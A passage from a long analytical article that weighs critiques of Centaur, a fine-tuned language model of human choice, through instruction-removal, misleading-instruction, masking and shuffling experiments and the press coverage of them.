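Centaur still performed significantly better on every task with the intact input than in any altered condition. The p-value was 0.006 for the instruction-free condition in the multiple-cue task and below 0.001 for the other eleven comparisons. Liu and Ding used a bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws random samples from the scores to estimate how much the difference between two conditions could vary by chance, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

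These p-values show that the drops were real but not how large they were. Liu and Ding put their analysis scripts on GitHub, but the paper prints no NLLs. It shows the results as bars without numbers, on an axis from 0 to 1 for the difference from the cognitive model.

How much Centaur could lose and still count as a winner is easiest to see on the bandit, for which *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* lists the scores with intact input:

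| Predictor | NLL | Typical probability of the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3.40 | 3% |
| Cognitive model | 2.76 | 6% |
| Llama | 2.45 | 9% |
| Centaur | 1.83 | 16% |

Centaur improves on random guessing by 1.57 and would have to lose 0.93 of that, or 59%, to fall level with the cognitive model. On the multiple-cue task, where Centaur scored 1.12 and the cognitive model 1.92, the typical probability it gives to a human answer could drop from 33% to 15% before its lead disappeared. Being ahead of the cognitive model on all four tasks therefore doesn't show whether Centaur's loss was small or large. On the garden task, Centaur could be ahead even with no information about the participant.

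Llama is a stronger baseline. Without the correct instruction, Centaur kept a significant lead over it on only two of the four tasks. On those two, the benefit of fine-tuning outweighed the missing instruction.

The misleading condition gives the clearest evidence on whether Centaur follows its instructions. If participants in the garden task rejected fewer than about 80% of the trees, a Centaur that gave J a probability of 0.99 on every trial would have done worse than the cognitive model. Centaur did better than the cognitive model, so on that assumption it was not following the instruction that strictly.

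The rule may still have had some influence. A model that gave J a probability of 0.7 on every trial would score 0.78 for the participant who accepts half of the trees, which is still better than the cognitive model's score. Comparing the misleading condition with the instruction-free condition would show the rule's effect, because the two inputs are otherwise identical, but the paper's text does not report this comparison.

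Centaur's success with the choice tokens alone is more surprising, because the cognitive models had access to the stimuli and payoffs. The order of a person's key presses evidently helps predict their choices in at least some tasks. On the other two tasks, Centaur did not significantly outperform the cognitive models when it had only the choice tokens.

### Liu and Ding's conclusion

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur "does not truly understand instructions in cognitive tasks" and relies on superficial statistical cues in the data. Whether that follows from the results depends on what else the procedure text reveals about a task.

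Liu and Ding do not identify the cues. They suggest that people tend to repeat or alternate their responses. The results with choice tokens alone are consistent with this suggestion, but Liu and Ding did not test it. The reading-test bias they cite as a parallel comes from a 2021 study by Ding and two colleagues.

The better scores with intact input are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Liu and Ding acknowledge that these scores show Centaur "remains sensitive to contextual information". They suggest that the original texts may have helped because they resembled those in Centaur's training data. This is plausible, because Centaur was trained on transcripts of the same tasks from many other participants, but it is untested. One way to check would be to reword the instructions completely without changing their meaning.

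Liu and Ding end with the broader claim that Centaur's limited language comprehension hinders its potential as a foundation model of cognition, and that language comprehension may remain "the key bottleneck" for general models of this kind. Four tasks and one fine-tuned model are thin support for that. The comparison includes Llama only with its input intact, so the study does not show whether Llama would have followed the J rule before it was fine-tuned into Centaur. Fine-tuning on psychology experiments may have weakened Llama's ability to follow such instructions, but if Llama would also have failed to follow the rule, that training has little to do with the problem.

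Liu and Ding also limit their claim. They call Centaur "a valuable tool for cognitive research" and write that its failure to follow instructions precisely does not invalidate the general approach. They conclude that researchers should validate such models on unusual test samples, and in the abstract of the preprint version they call for more diverse tests on material unlike the training data.

### From "always J" to "option A"

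In February 2026, The Brighter Side of News covered the study in *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. The article described the design accurately, quoting the J rule in full, explaining all three conditions and mentioning that Centaur did best with intact input. It was less accurate about the lesson. It recommended test samples that "strip away surface cues", but Liu and Ding had removed the explanation of the task and left the surface cues in place.

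The press release described a different, simpler experiment, in which the researchers replaced multiple-choice prompts with the instruction "Please choose option A" and Centaur kept choosing the "correct answers". Live Science gave the same account in May 2026 and added that the changed questions had been "used to train Centaur".

The instruction in the paper was the J rule, which doesn't mention "option A". The change could be a harmless simplification, since both versions tell the model to give one fixed answer. The phrase "correct answers" is more misleading, because it suggests that Centaur was solving problems. Liu and Ding measured how well it predicted people's choices, which have no correct answers.

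In the garden example, the participant rejected a tree that would have earned 50 points, which was a mistake in the game. Centaur scores well on that trial if it gives a high probability to the rejection, whereas a model that gave a high probability to the correct choice would score badly.

The press release also makes Centaur's task look like answering test questions. A student who is told to choose A but keeps giving correct answers has understood the questions and ignored the instruction. Centaur's task was to continue a record of a person's behaviour, which showed what that person had done on every earlier trial. The press release doesn't mention this record, the most obvious source of Centaur's predictions.

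Neuroscience News made a stronger claim than the press release. It published an item credited to Bei Yan of Science China Press, with context added by its own staff. In the question-and-answer section, it claimed that the study "proves" a model can look human on the surface "while being completely hollow underneath". Liu and Ding wrote that their findings "suggest" a lack of understanding. They also found that Centaur lost accuracy on every task when they removed information, so the content of its input made some difference.

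### Comments from Ding and from an outside researcher

Ding's comments to Live Science were milder than much of the coverage. Ding wrote that the work was "not intended to deny the value of Centaur" but to distinguish between "performing well" and "performing well for the right reasons". Ding compared a model that relies on shortcuts to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers without understanding the material. Without stress tests, researchers might conclude too early that a unified model captures human cognition and overlook the problems that remain.

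Ding also recommended testing whether a model trained on one task can solve new tasks that need the same knowledge. The Nature team had done something close to this with the magic-carpet story and Maggie's farm. Live Science points out that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success with held-out participants and new scenarios. They mention that success in the first paragraph of their paper, but all four tasks they chose were in Centaur's training data. The study therefore leaves open whether Centaur depends more on instructions in unfamiliar experiments, where it cannot draw on thousands of transcripts of the same task.

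Chris Burr, a senior researcher at the UK's Alan Turing Institute who had no part in either study, told Live Science that most leading AI models are flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, and that the usual measures reward fit more than understanding. In his view, a model has to do more than predict behaviour to capture something meaningful about cognition.

Burr did not think that Liu and Ding had refuted the broader programme, because they had tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with its context intact. But Burr said they had "done enough to shift the burden of proof". Centaur's makers would then have to show that the model uses the instructions in the way they assume. Live Science asked them about the new study but had received no reply by publication.

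## What an ignored instruction does and does not show

Liu and Ding's argument that Centaur does not truly understand its instructions runs roughly as follows:

1. Without the task instruction, or with a false one in its place, Centaur's input lacks the information needed to do the task.
2. A model that understood and followed its instructions would then predict at chance level or, if told to, answer J every time.
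3. Centaur still performed well, because it beat the cognitive models.
4. It must therefore have used superficial statistical cues, which is a kind of overfitting.
5. What holds for the four tasks holds for Centaur in general.

Liu and Ding state the first three steps almost in these words. The fourth combines their conclusion with a remark about overfitting from their introduction, and the fifth is implicit in their wording of the conclusion. Each step has a weakness, though some of these weaknesses are as much a problem for Centaur's makers as for its critics.

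### What the trial record gives away

In the garden task, a reader can infer most of what the deleted instruction said from the trials. The record of a single rejected tree is enough to work out that J means "reject", that the alternative is to accept, and that some trees are worth planting. The other key's meaning becomes clear the first time the participant presses it. The instruction also explained the aim, but that is easy to guess from the points.

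Liu and Ding anticipated this objection. Their answer is the misleading instruction and the condition with only choice tokens.

The misleading instruction does not solve the problem because, as *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* points out in an appendix, it contradicts the task but removes no information. The trees, presses and points remain, so a model that ignores the J rule can infer the task as easily as before. This condition tests whether Centaur follows an instruction, not whether it can work out what the participant was doing.

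Giving Centaur only the choice tokens does solve this problem, because nobody could reconstruct the garden task from a string of Js and Is. But even a model that understood the task perfectly would have to use patterns in the string, since it would have nothing else to use. Centaur's success in this condition shows that the patterns are informative and that Centaur can exploit them, but not that it relies on them when it can also see the trees and the points. The language researchers who invented this kind of test had the same difficulty, so Gururangan's team went on to test models that read both sentences.

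### Predicting a person who disobeys

Liu and Ding expected that a model following instructions would always answer J. But Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do next. For a predictor, an instruction is evidence about how the participant will behave, and what the participant has already done is usually better evidence.

Suppose a research assistant is told that a participant has been instructed to press J every time, and then sees the participant press I on half of the trials. The assistant would stop predicting J even if they understood the instruction perfectly. Liu and Ding do not discuss this possibility, although their misleading condition creates the same situation. Its instruction is to press J on every trial, but the choices recorded below it come from a person who never saw that instruction.

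A small calculation shows how quickly a good predictor would abandon the rule. Suppose it starts with a 90% belief that the participant follows the J rule and slips on 2% of presses. It gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that the participant chooses evenly between J and I. After three presses of J and three of I, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the participant is following the rule:

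(0.9 × 0.98³ × 0.02³) / (0.9 × 0.98³ × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.5⁶) ≈ 0.004

That is about 0.4%. The order of the presses does not affect this final figure, but one possible order shows where the belief collapses:

| Presses so far | Belief that the person follows the rule | Predicted chance of J next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 93% |
| J | 95% | 95% |
| J, I | 41% | 70% |
| J, I, I | 3% | 51% |
| J, I, I, J | 5% | 53% |
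| J, I, I, J, J | 10% | 55% |
| J, I, I, J, J, I | 0.4% | 50% |

Two presses of I are enough to bring the prediction close to even. Over these six presses, the predictor's losses add up to 6.46, compared with 4.16 for a model that assumed even choices from the start. The difference of 2.30 is almost exactly the natural logarithm of 10. It cannot grow beyond that however long the session lasts, because the predictor initially gave the better hypothesis a probability of one in ten. Psych-101 has about 178 choices per participant, and over a session of that length, initially trusting the rule would raise the average NLL by only 0.013.

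Liu and Ding report averages over whole sessions. A model that followed the J rule at first but soon stopped would have nearly the same average as one that never followed it, so their results can't distinguish the two.

Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, describe it in a way that fits the first possibility. In the supplement to their preprint, they write that to predict what comes next in a record, Centaur has to make inferences about the person who produced it. They also cite earlier work suggesting that models which learn from their prompts implicitly carry out Bayesian inference. Neither statement is evidence that Centaur handled the J rule this way, and it may have ignored the rule from the start.

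The first choice of each session would provide a cleaner test, because the transcript then contains the rule and the first tree but no choices that disobey the rule. Researchers could compare the probability Centaur gives to J when the rule names J, when it names I, and when there is no rule. If the probability were the same in all three cases, the rule would have no effect on Centaur's prediction even at the start. If it were higher with the J rule and lower with the I rule than with no rule, Centaur would be using the rule, and any later departure from it would need a different explanation. The participant's choice would not matter, because the test compares only Centaur's probabilities. Liu and Ding's paper does not report first choices separately.

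In the Nature study, Binz and colleagues gave Centaur gambles and delayed payments one at a time, without the person's earlier choices. Centaur still matched the cognitive models, so it can make some use of the text it is given even without past behaviour to copy. But each trial describes the gamble or payment in full, so this result does not show how much the instruction contributed.

The J rule also differs from the instructions in Psych-101 because it refers to tokens and output and is worded to override every other rule. Liu and Ding meant it as an order to the model, and a commercial chatbot probably ought to obey it. Centaur's makers started from a model that hadn't been trained to obey such orders, then taught it to imitate people in experiments. Disobeying the order shows that Centaur is a poor assistant, but it may still have a good grasp of what the participants were doing.

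### Weak opponents

Liu and Ding's prediction was about chance level, but the yardstick in their results is the cognitive models. The two are far apart only if the cognitive models are good. On the scale that Oh and Gobet use, where random guessing scores 0, the published results for the four tasks come out as follows:

| Task | Cognitive model | Centaur, intact input |
|---|---|---|
| Spatially correlated bandit | 0.19 | 0.46 |
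| Multiple-cue judgement | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Garden task | −0.31 | 0.45 |
| Average of 34 experiments | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The four tasks were chosen because Centaur's lead over the cognitive models was largest on them. That lead is large mainly because the cognitive models do so badly on these tasks. Centaur's own scores on them are typical of its scores overall.

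The garden model's NLL of 0.91 on held-out participants points to a problem with the model itself, so beating it is no sign of skill. The model gives accepting a tree a weight of exp(β × v), where v is the tree's estimated value, and gives rejecting it a weight of 1. If β is zero, both choices are equally likely and the NLL is 0.69. A fitting procedure that found the best parameters would therefore never do worse than 0.69 on its training data. Either the procedure missed the best parameters or the held-out participants behaved very differently from the rest, and the first seems more likely.

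The evaluation also handicaps cognitive models more generally, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually fit such a model to one person and test it on other trials by the same person. They followed the Nature team's procedure in their own study to keep the results comparable, but they describe it as a disadvantage for the traditional models.

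Some of the competing cognitive models also cannot represent habit. Unlike the Rescorla–Wagner formula, the formulas that Binz and colleagues print for the garden task, multiple-cue judgement and the spatially correlated bandit have no term for repeating the last choice. Where people tend to repeat their choices, a model given only their key presses has information that these cognitive models cannot use.

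Habit can be worth a lot. Namazova and colleagues describe a model with a single adjustable number, the probability of repeating the previous choice. In a task where the better of two options changes halfway through, it predicts most of an adaptive participant's choices and misses mainly the switch, though it knows nothing about rewards. If a person repeats the last choice 80% of the time, such a model has an NLL of

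−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

which is well below the 0.69 of random guessing between two keys.

All this weakens the claim that Centaur "performed well" without its instructions. Guessing is enough to beat the cognitive model on the garden task, and Oh and Gobet's results suggest that Centaur can win this way. When they left it only a list of the available keys and the earlier presses, it scored 0.69, exactly chance.

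But the weak baselines are at least as much of a problem for the Nature paper, whose main result was Centaur's lead over them. If Centaur can keep that lead on some tasks when given only a string of key presses, the lead is poor evidence that it understands those tasks or even uses the stimuli. Liu and Ding's experiment supports this point whether or not one accepts their own conclusion.

### Overfitting or shortcut

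Liu and Ding present their experiment as a test of whether a model's high performance comes from overfitting. Overfitting in the usual sense would make Centaur predict new people poorly, but it does well on held-out participants.

Centaur's developers also seem to have guarded against overfitting. Oh and Gobet noticed that the published training script specifies five passes through the data, while the Nature paper reports one. They infer that the team kept an early version of the model.

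"Shortcut" is a better word than "overfitting" for what Liu and Ding looked for, because their test changes the information in the input, not the participants. Overfitting usually shrinks with more data or less training. A shortcut based on a common human habit would remain after either change. Researchers would need different test material to expose it, so Liu and Ding are right to recommend unusual test samples.

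Overfitting may still explain why Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, because a model overfitted to familiar wording would lose accuracy when that wording was removed. The accuracy Centaur kept would then be a sign that it was also using a shortcut.

A model that only has to predict key presses can reasonably rely on people's real habits. But the title of the Nature paper presents Centaur as a model that can "capture human cognition", and the criticism of that claim is fair.

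### How much the instruction was worth

Liu and Ding's results do not show how large Centaur's loss was without the instruction. Oh and Gobet later repeated the deletion on 32 experiments, including the same four, and published the scores. The last column shows how much of Centaur's improvement over random guessing disappeared:

| Task | With instruction | Without | Chance | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
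| Garden task | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Multiple-cue judgement | 1.14 | 1.19 | 2.20 | 5% |
| Spatially correlated bandit | 1.82 | 1.95 | 3.40 | 8% |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 17% |
| Iowa gambling task | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.39 | 35% |
| Virtual subway network | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 67% |

Centaur kept at least 83% of its advantage over guessing on Liu and Ding's four tasks, which supports their main observation more clearly than a comparison with the cognitive models could. The garden figure needs some caution, because Centaur scored 0.49 in Oh and Gobet's software even with the instruction, compared with 0.38 in the Nature study. The difference in software may hide a loss that Liu and Ding detected.

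The scores may also explain why Centaur, without its instruction, beat Llama on only two of the four tasks. Llama's published scores with intact input are 0.50 on the garden task and 0.66 on multi-task reinforcement learning, almost the same as Centaur's scores without the instruction. On the other two tasks, Llama scored 1.28 and 2.45, so Centaur could lose some accuracy and still beat it.

The last two rows of the table show the risk of generalising from four tasks. In the Iowa gambling task, where people draw from four decks of cards with different gains and losses, Centaur lost about a third of its advantage without the instruction. In the virtual subway network, where people navigate with four direction keys and a key that ends the round, it lost about two thirds. (The chance level for this task is approximate because walls block some moves.) If Liu and Ding had picked these two tasks,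 they would have found that Centaur depends heavily on its instructions.

These uneven losses make more sense if Centaur uses the content of the instructions, and if some instructions contain more information that the trials do not quickly reveal. The unfamiliarity of a transcript without an instruction cannot easily explain them. Every transcript in the training data had an instruction, so removing it should be about equally strange in all of them.

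But Centaur may take only quite basic information from an instruction. In one experiment, people sample from two lotteries, decide when to stop, and then make a final choice. Deleting the instruction but keeping the trial details doubled Centaur's NLL, from 0.47 to 0.95. When Oh and Gobet instead replaced the instruction with a minimal statement of the possible responses and also blanked out the trial details, the NLL was only 0.54. In that task, most of the instruction's value seems to come from telling the model which answers are possible, and the model could use that information without understanding what a lottery is.

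### How far the conclusion reaches

Liu and Ding's experiment shows that, on tasks like these four, Centaur can predict people well without being told what the task is. Its success with ordinary transcripts therefore cannot show that it has understood the instruction, and its makers' claim that it meets Newell's language criterion needs further elaboration. The experiment also shows that a command at the top of the transcript does not control Centaur's predictions for the rest of the session.

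The experiment does not establish that Centaur fails to understand the tasks. A model could get the same scores by inferring a task from its trials, or by reading a false rule correctly and then discarding it because the participant plainly wasn't following it. The experiment also does not establish that Centaur relies on superficial cues when it has the whole transcript. Three of the four conditions, including the intact one, left the stimuli and payoffs in place, and the fourth removed them along with everything else except the choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more general objection that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. That objection would stand even if Centaur followed every instruction perfectly.

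## Separating past choices from the content of the task

In all of Liu and Ding's conditions, Centaur's input still included the person's choices on earlier trials. Researchers have tested how much its accuracy depends on those choices, both by removing only the choices from the transcript and by removing everything else. The results differ greatly from task to task.

### How one choice helps predict the next

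People's successive choices are rarely independent, a pattern known as sequential dependence. Some people tend to repeat their last response, while others tend to alternate. If someone choosing between two keys repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a rule based only on this tendency scores an NLL of 0.50, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. The opposite rule predicts someone who alternates 80% of the time equally well.

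A model can learn the person's habit during the session. Suppose it initially treats every repetition rate as equally likely, and the person then repeats a choice in s of n opportunities. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of another repetition at (s + 1) / (n + 2), which is 0.75 after eight repetitions in ten opportunities. Over 178 choices, the average session in Psych-101, this predictor would score about 0.52, so having to learn the habit from scratch barely worsens its score.

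Similar strings of key presses can have different causes, however. One person may repeat a key out of habit, whatever happens. Another may stay with a key after a win and switch after a loss. If every press has an 80% chance of winning, the person who follows the payoffs also repeats 80% of the time, and nobody could tell the two people apart from their keys. These are the best possible NLLs for each person, depending on what the predictor can see:

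| Person | Keys and payoffs | Keys only | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats out of habit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

For the person who follows the payoffs, hiding the payoffs removes 72% of the predictor's advantage over guessing, and hiding the keys removes all of it. The losses add up to more than 100% because the predictor has to combine two pieces of information, which key the person pressed last and whether that press won.

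The design of an experiment can also create sequential dependence. In one large set of gambling problems in Psych-101, people face the same pair of gambles several times in a row, so anyone with a clear preference will keep pressing the same key. A choice history can be useful even without sequential dependence, because it shows how often someone presses each key.

### Removing the task or the history

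In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when given no psychological task, but underperformed on other tasks when the choice history was removed. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from sequential dependencies in human choices, and that it "may have learned a shortcut that is insensitive to psychological tasks".

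The study covered four experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reconstructs what Xie and Zhu removed in three of them:

- **Spatially correlated bandit.** They deleted the purpose of the game, the reward structure and every payoff. Centaur saw the available options, a marker at the start of each block and the person's choices.
- **Multiple-cue judgement.** They deleted the cues on which people based their estimates. What remained was two sentences of instruction and a string of numbers, each one of nine possible answers.
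- **Multi-attribute choice.** In this task, people choose between options that differ in several attributes. Xie and Zhu kept the description of the task but put each trial in a prompt of its own, so Centaur could not see any earlier ones.

Oh and Gobet later ran Centaur on the first two tasks with only the possible responses and the choice history, which allows a check on Xie and Zhu's claim. On the bandit task, Centaur scored 2.62 and the cognitive model 2.76, where lower is better. On multiple-cue judgement, they were nearly tied at 1.94 and 1.92. With the full input, Centaur scored 1.82 on the bandit task and 1.14 on multiple-cue judgement. The history was therefore enough for Centaur to match or beat the cognitive models on these tasks, but its predictions were much better when the input also included the content.

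The bandit result is also weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. Neighbouring options have similar payoffs, so someone who has found a good area will probably keep choosing options in or near it. Their choices therefore show roughly where the high payoffs are, even after a researcher deletes the payoffs. A model that follows those choices is using the payoffs indirectly, because the person who made the choices could see them.

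### What earlier choices reveal about a person

The multi-attribute choice task shows why the effect of removing the history of past choices is hard to interpret. With the full input, Centaur predicts people's choices almost perfectly, with an NLL of 0.06 against 0.19 for the cognitive model. With only the history, it scores 0.74, slightly worse than random guessing. Centaur's success therefore cannot be explained by a rule that uses only past choices, such as predicting that people will repeat them. Yet Xie and Zhu removed the history from this task, among others, and report that Centaur underperformed without it.

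These results are compatible because earlier trials show how a person decides. Suppose two thirds of the participants add up all the attributes, while one third look only at the most important one. When these strategies favour different options, a model with no data on the person's earlier choices can do no better than assign a probability of 2/3 to the more common choice. Its NLL on such trials would be 0.64, not much better than guessing. One such trial reveals which strategy the person uses, so a model given that trial can predict the rest perfectly. The model needs the options as well as the choice, because either strategy can lead to the same key press.

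Xie and Zhu removed earlier trials completely, including the options. Centaur could therefore have performed worse because it no longer had evidence of the person's strategy, so the result does not show that it had been copying a pattern of key presses. The same applies to the test in which Binz and colleagues presented gambles and delayed payments one at a time and Centaur's performance fell to the level of the cognitive models.

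Data from people who completed several tasks give more direct evidence that a history of choices describes the person who made them. For *Cross-Centaur* (2026), Asano, Suganuma and colleagues collected 261,551 decisions from 591 participants across twelve tasks of four types: bandits, trade-offs such as gambles, learning categories or quantities, and social decisions. They assigned each participant three tasks from each of two types, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's record in another.

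On held-out participants, this model beat a version of Centaur by 0.04 to 0.08 when the two tasks came from different categories. Part of that lead may come from training on this kind of data. But when Asano and colleagues altered the prompts, they found that the gains depended on using the right person's record. A description of the other task was not enough, so the earlier choices must have contained information about the individual. Some of that information could be a general tendency to repeat choices, which also differs between people.

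### Four channels of information

Xie and Zhu treated everything in a transcript other than the choices as a single block of task information. Oh and Gobet divided that block into three parts, which gave them four channels:

P(next choice | I, S, F, C)

I is the task instruction, and S is the stimuli, including those on the current trial. F is the feedback after each past choice, and C is the choice history. They used this division to define two versions of the shortcut hypothesis.

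*History sufficiency* is the claim that a model given C can predict just as well without the other three channels. *Format sufficiency* is the claim that the model needs only C and the arrangement of each trial. For example, a transcript might show that a tree appeared, the person pressed J and some points followed. The model could use that arrangement without information about which tree appeared or how many points it earned.

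To test both hypotheses, they ran each experiment under four conditions. Applied to the first trial of the garden task, the conditions leave roughly this:

| Condition | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Original | Full instruction. Leafiness 4, branchiness 1, North garden. Pressed J: 0 points, accepting would have earned 50. |
| Instruction removed | The same trial, without the instruction. |
| Content masked | A list of the possible keys. A tree. Pressed J: some points. |
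| History only | A list of the possible keys. Pressed J. |

Earlier critics had not masked the content while keeping the format. If the format alone were sufficient, a model should do as well when "some points" replaces the actual number.

Oh and Gobet applied the conditions to 32 of the 46 test experiments. They left out memory tests in which the person has to recall the stimulus, because replacing "apple" with "a word" would remove the answer.

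### How much accuracy remains

To compare tasks with different numbers of options, Oh and Gobet calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives each change. They call this retention:

R = (ln k − NLL ablated) / (ln k − NLL original)

Here k is the number of possible responses. R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it falls to chance level. Suppose a model scores 0.45 on a two-option task and 0.49 after an ablation. Then

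R = (0.693 − 0.49) / (0.693 − 0.45) = 0.84

so the model has kept 84% of its advantage. If its NLL rose to 0.72 instead, R would be −0.11, because the model would now be doing worse than guessing.

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned eight smaller models on Psych-101 and, in the main analysis, tested them on the 27 experiments for which they could define a chance level. Average retention was 0.84 without the instruction, −0.12 with the content masked and −0.26 with only the history. Each of these drops was statistically significant and appeared in all eight models. Removing the instruction accounted for 12.5% of the total loss, masking the stimuli and feedback for 75.7%, and removing the format of the trials for 11.7%. Oh and Gobet rejected both versions of the shortcut hypothesis.

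The main results come from smaller models, but an appendix lists the scores of Centaur itself under the same conditions. Putting those scores into the formula gives a similar average and a very different median:

| Retention over 27 experiments | Instruction removed | Content masked | History only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight smaller models, average | 0.84 | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Centaur, average | 0.89 | −0.21 | −0.24 |
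| Centaur, median | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

On a typical task, Centaur kept about half of its advantage without the content and about a quarter with only the history. It usually stayed at or above chance. With only the history, the smaller models did so on at least 20 of the 27 tasks.

### Why the averages are negative

A few extreme values pull the averages down. The most extreme is Centaur's retention of about −7 with history only on a task called probabilistic instrumental learning. Without this task, Centaur's average would be 0.01 instead of −0.24. As Oh and Gobet point out, retention is unstable here because the models' initial advantage over guessing is only about 0.2, and dividing by such a small number exaggerates any loss.

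Masking can also hide which options were available, most clearly in the two-step task. In one version, a session involves four spaceships, but each trial offers only two. The original transcript names those two. The masked transcript lists all four keys at the start and then mentions only "spaceships", so the model has no information about which two keys the person could press. Guessing among four keys gives an NLL of ln 4, or 1.39. Centaur did better than that, scoring 1.18 with the content masked and 1.23 with only the history. But Oh and Gobet set the chance level at ln 2, or 0.69, because each trial has two options. By that standard, Centaur's retention is below −2.

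Something similar may have happened in probabilistic instrumental learning. Centaur's negative log-likelihood with the content masked was 2.07, close to the 2.08 that random guessing among eight keys would give.

In such tasks, part of the value that Oh and Gobet attribute to "content" comes simply from information about which answers are available. A model could use that information without understanding treasure, planets or payoffs. The 75.7% figure therefore probably overstates how much the models depend on the meaning of what people saw.

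The ranking of the channels is more robust. Five tasks account for nearly all of Centaur's negative retention: three versions of the two-step task, probabilistic instrumental learning and a bandit with changing payoffs. On the other 22 tasks, its average retention was 0.88 without the instruction, 0.47 with the content masked and 0.39 with only the history. Masking the content still accounts for about two thirds of the total loss for these tasks.

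Unfamiliar wording may also lower the masked scores. Centaur was trained on transcripts with real numbers, and it might process "some points" as an unusual payoff. Oh and Gobet suggest this explanation for two tasks where the models predicted better from the history alone than from the masked trials. One was the virtual subway network, where average retention was 0.57 with history only and 0.37 with masked content.

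This also changes how to interpret Centaur's much worse scores when Oh and Gobet deleted the instructions of the subway and Iowa gambling tasks. In the subway task, Centaur scored 1.46 without the instruction but 1.30 with only a list of keys and the person's past choices (lower is better). In the Iowa task, the scores were 1.08 and 0.97. Centaur did better with far less information, as long as it had the list of keys. Deleting the instruction may therefore have hurt Centaur largely because it also removed the list of possible responses, or because the trials misled Centaur without an explanation of them.

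The masks also leave in some task content. In the Columbia card task, people turn over cards until they decide to stop or hit a losing card. The masked transcript hides the number of points but still shows whether each card was a gain or a loss. In the horizon task, the masked transcript still shows which keys the experimenter told the person to press. Because the model still receives this content, its masked score understates how much it relies on content.

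### Tasks where the history is nearly enough

Averages and medians hide the most useful result, which is how much the tasks differ. These are Centaur's own scores:

| Task | Full input | Content masked | History only | Chance | Advantage kept with history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa gambling task | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 87% |
| Columbia card task | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 83% |
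| Four-armed bandit | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 78% |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 53% |
| Spatially correlated bandit | 1.82 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.40 | 49% |
| Multiple-cue judgement | 1.14 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 24% |
| Garden task | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | about 0% |
| Multi-attribute choice | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | none |

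The tasks near the top let people choose the same options repeatedly. Someone who has settled on a deck of cards in the Iowa task will often choose it again, and a model can predict this from earlier choices without information about what the deck pays. In the Columbia card task, one key turns over another card and the other stops the round. People often turn over several cards before stopping, so a model can do well by predicting another card most of the time.

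In the tasks near the bottom, the right response depends on what appears on each trial. A person in the garden task may accept one tree and reject the next because the trees are different. Their last key press is then little help in predicting the next one, and a model that cannot see the tree has almost no information to base a prediction on.

The history sufficiency hypothesis fails on all 27 tasks, because Centaur always predicted worse with only the history than with the full input. But this hypothesis is stronger than anything the critics had claimed. Xie and Zhu wrote that "much" of Centaur's advantage comes from sequential dependencies. On the Iowa task and the four-armed bandit, the history alone is enough to produce most of that advantage.

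Oh and Gobet also never removed the choice history while keeping the stimuli and feedback. All four of their conditions include the past choices, so the study measures what the other channels add to the history but not the reverse. The order of removal matters when channels work together. For the person who stays after a win and switches after a loss, hiding the payoffs first would attribute 72% of the drop in performance to the payoffs, while hiding the past choices first would attribute all of it to the choices. The 75.7% therefore depends on the order of removal and is not a fixed share of Centaur's ability that comes from content.

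### Shuffling the order of the trials

A model can use the content of a task and still rely on the order of the trials when the order doesn't matter. To test for this, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials in a transcript 50 times for each choice they wanted to predict, and measured how much the model's probabilities varied across orders.

They used two experiments that call for opposite behaviour. In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one that fits least well with the others. The experimenters drew each set independently and gave no feedback, so the order of earlier trials carries no information about the current choice. Across 768 participants, the fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed when the trials were shuffled.

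In the intertemporal-choice task, people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Each new offer depends on their last answer, so that the offers approach the point at which a person finds the two payments equally attractive. Shuffling these trials produces a sequence that could not have occurred in the real experiment. The models' predictions for the 1,295 participants changed with shuffling, as Oh and Gobet had expected.

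The odd-one-out result is good evidence that Centaur was not just copying the most recent choice or alternating with it, because a model doing either would have changed its predictions whenever shuffling put a different choice last. The result does not rule out a model that counts how often the person pressed each key, because shuffling leaves the counts unchanged. The masking test could have checked for this, but its 32 experiments did not include the odd-one-out task.

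The intertemporal result is less informative, because a model that understood the procedure and a model that only repeats the last choice should both be sensitive to order. Oh and Gobet interpret the two results together as a sign that the models adapt to what each task requires. But they had only one suitable task with independent trials, so it is unclear how general this ability is.

### What remains of the two critiques

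Xie and Zhu's central observation holds for a minority of tasks. The appendix scores and the published scores of the cognitive models allow a comparison on 26 experiments. (For the horizon and two-step tasks, the published score is an average over several data sets.) With only the choice history and a list of keys, Centaur beats the cognitive model on eight of them:

- the spatially correlated bandit, the four-armed bandit and a bandit with structured payoffs
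- two sets of gambling problems
- the Iowa gambling task
- multi-task reinforcement learning
- the garden task, where guessing is enough to win

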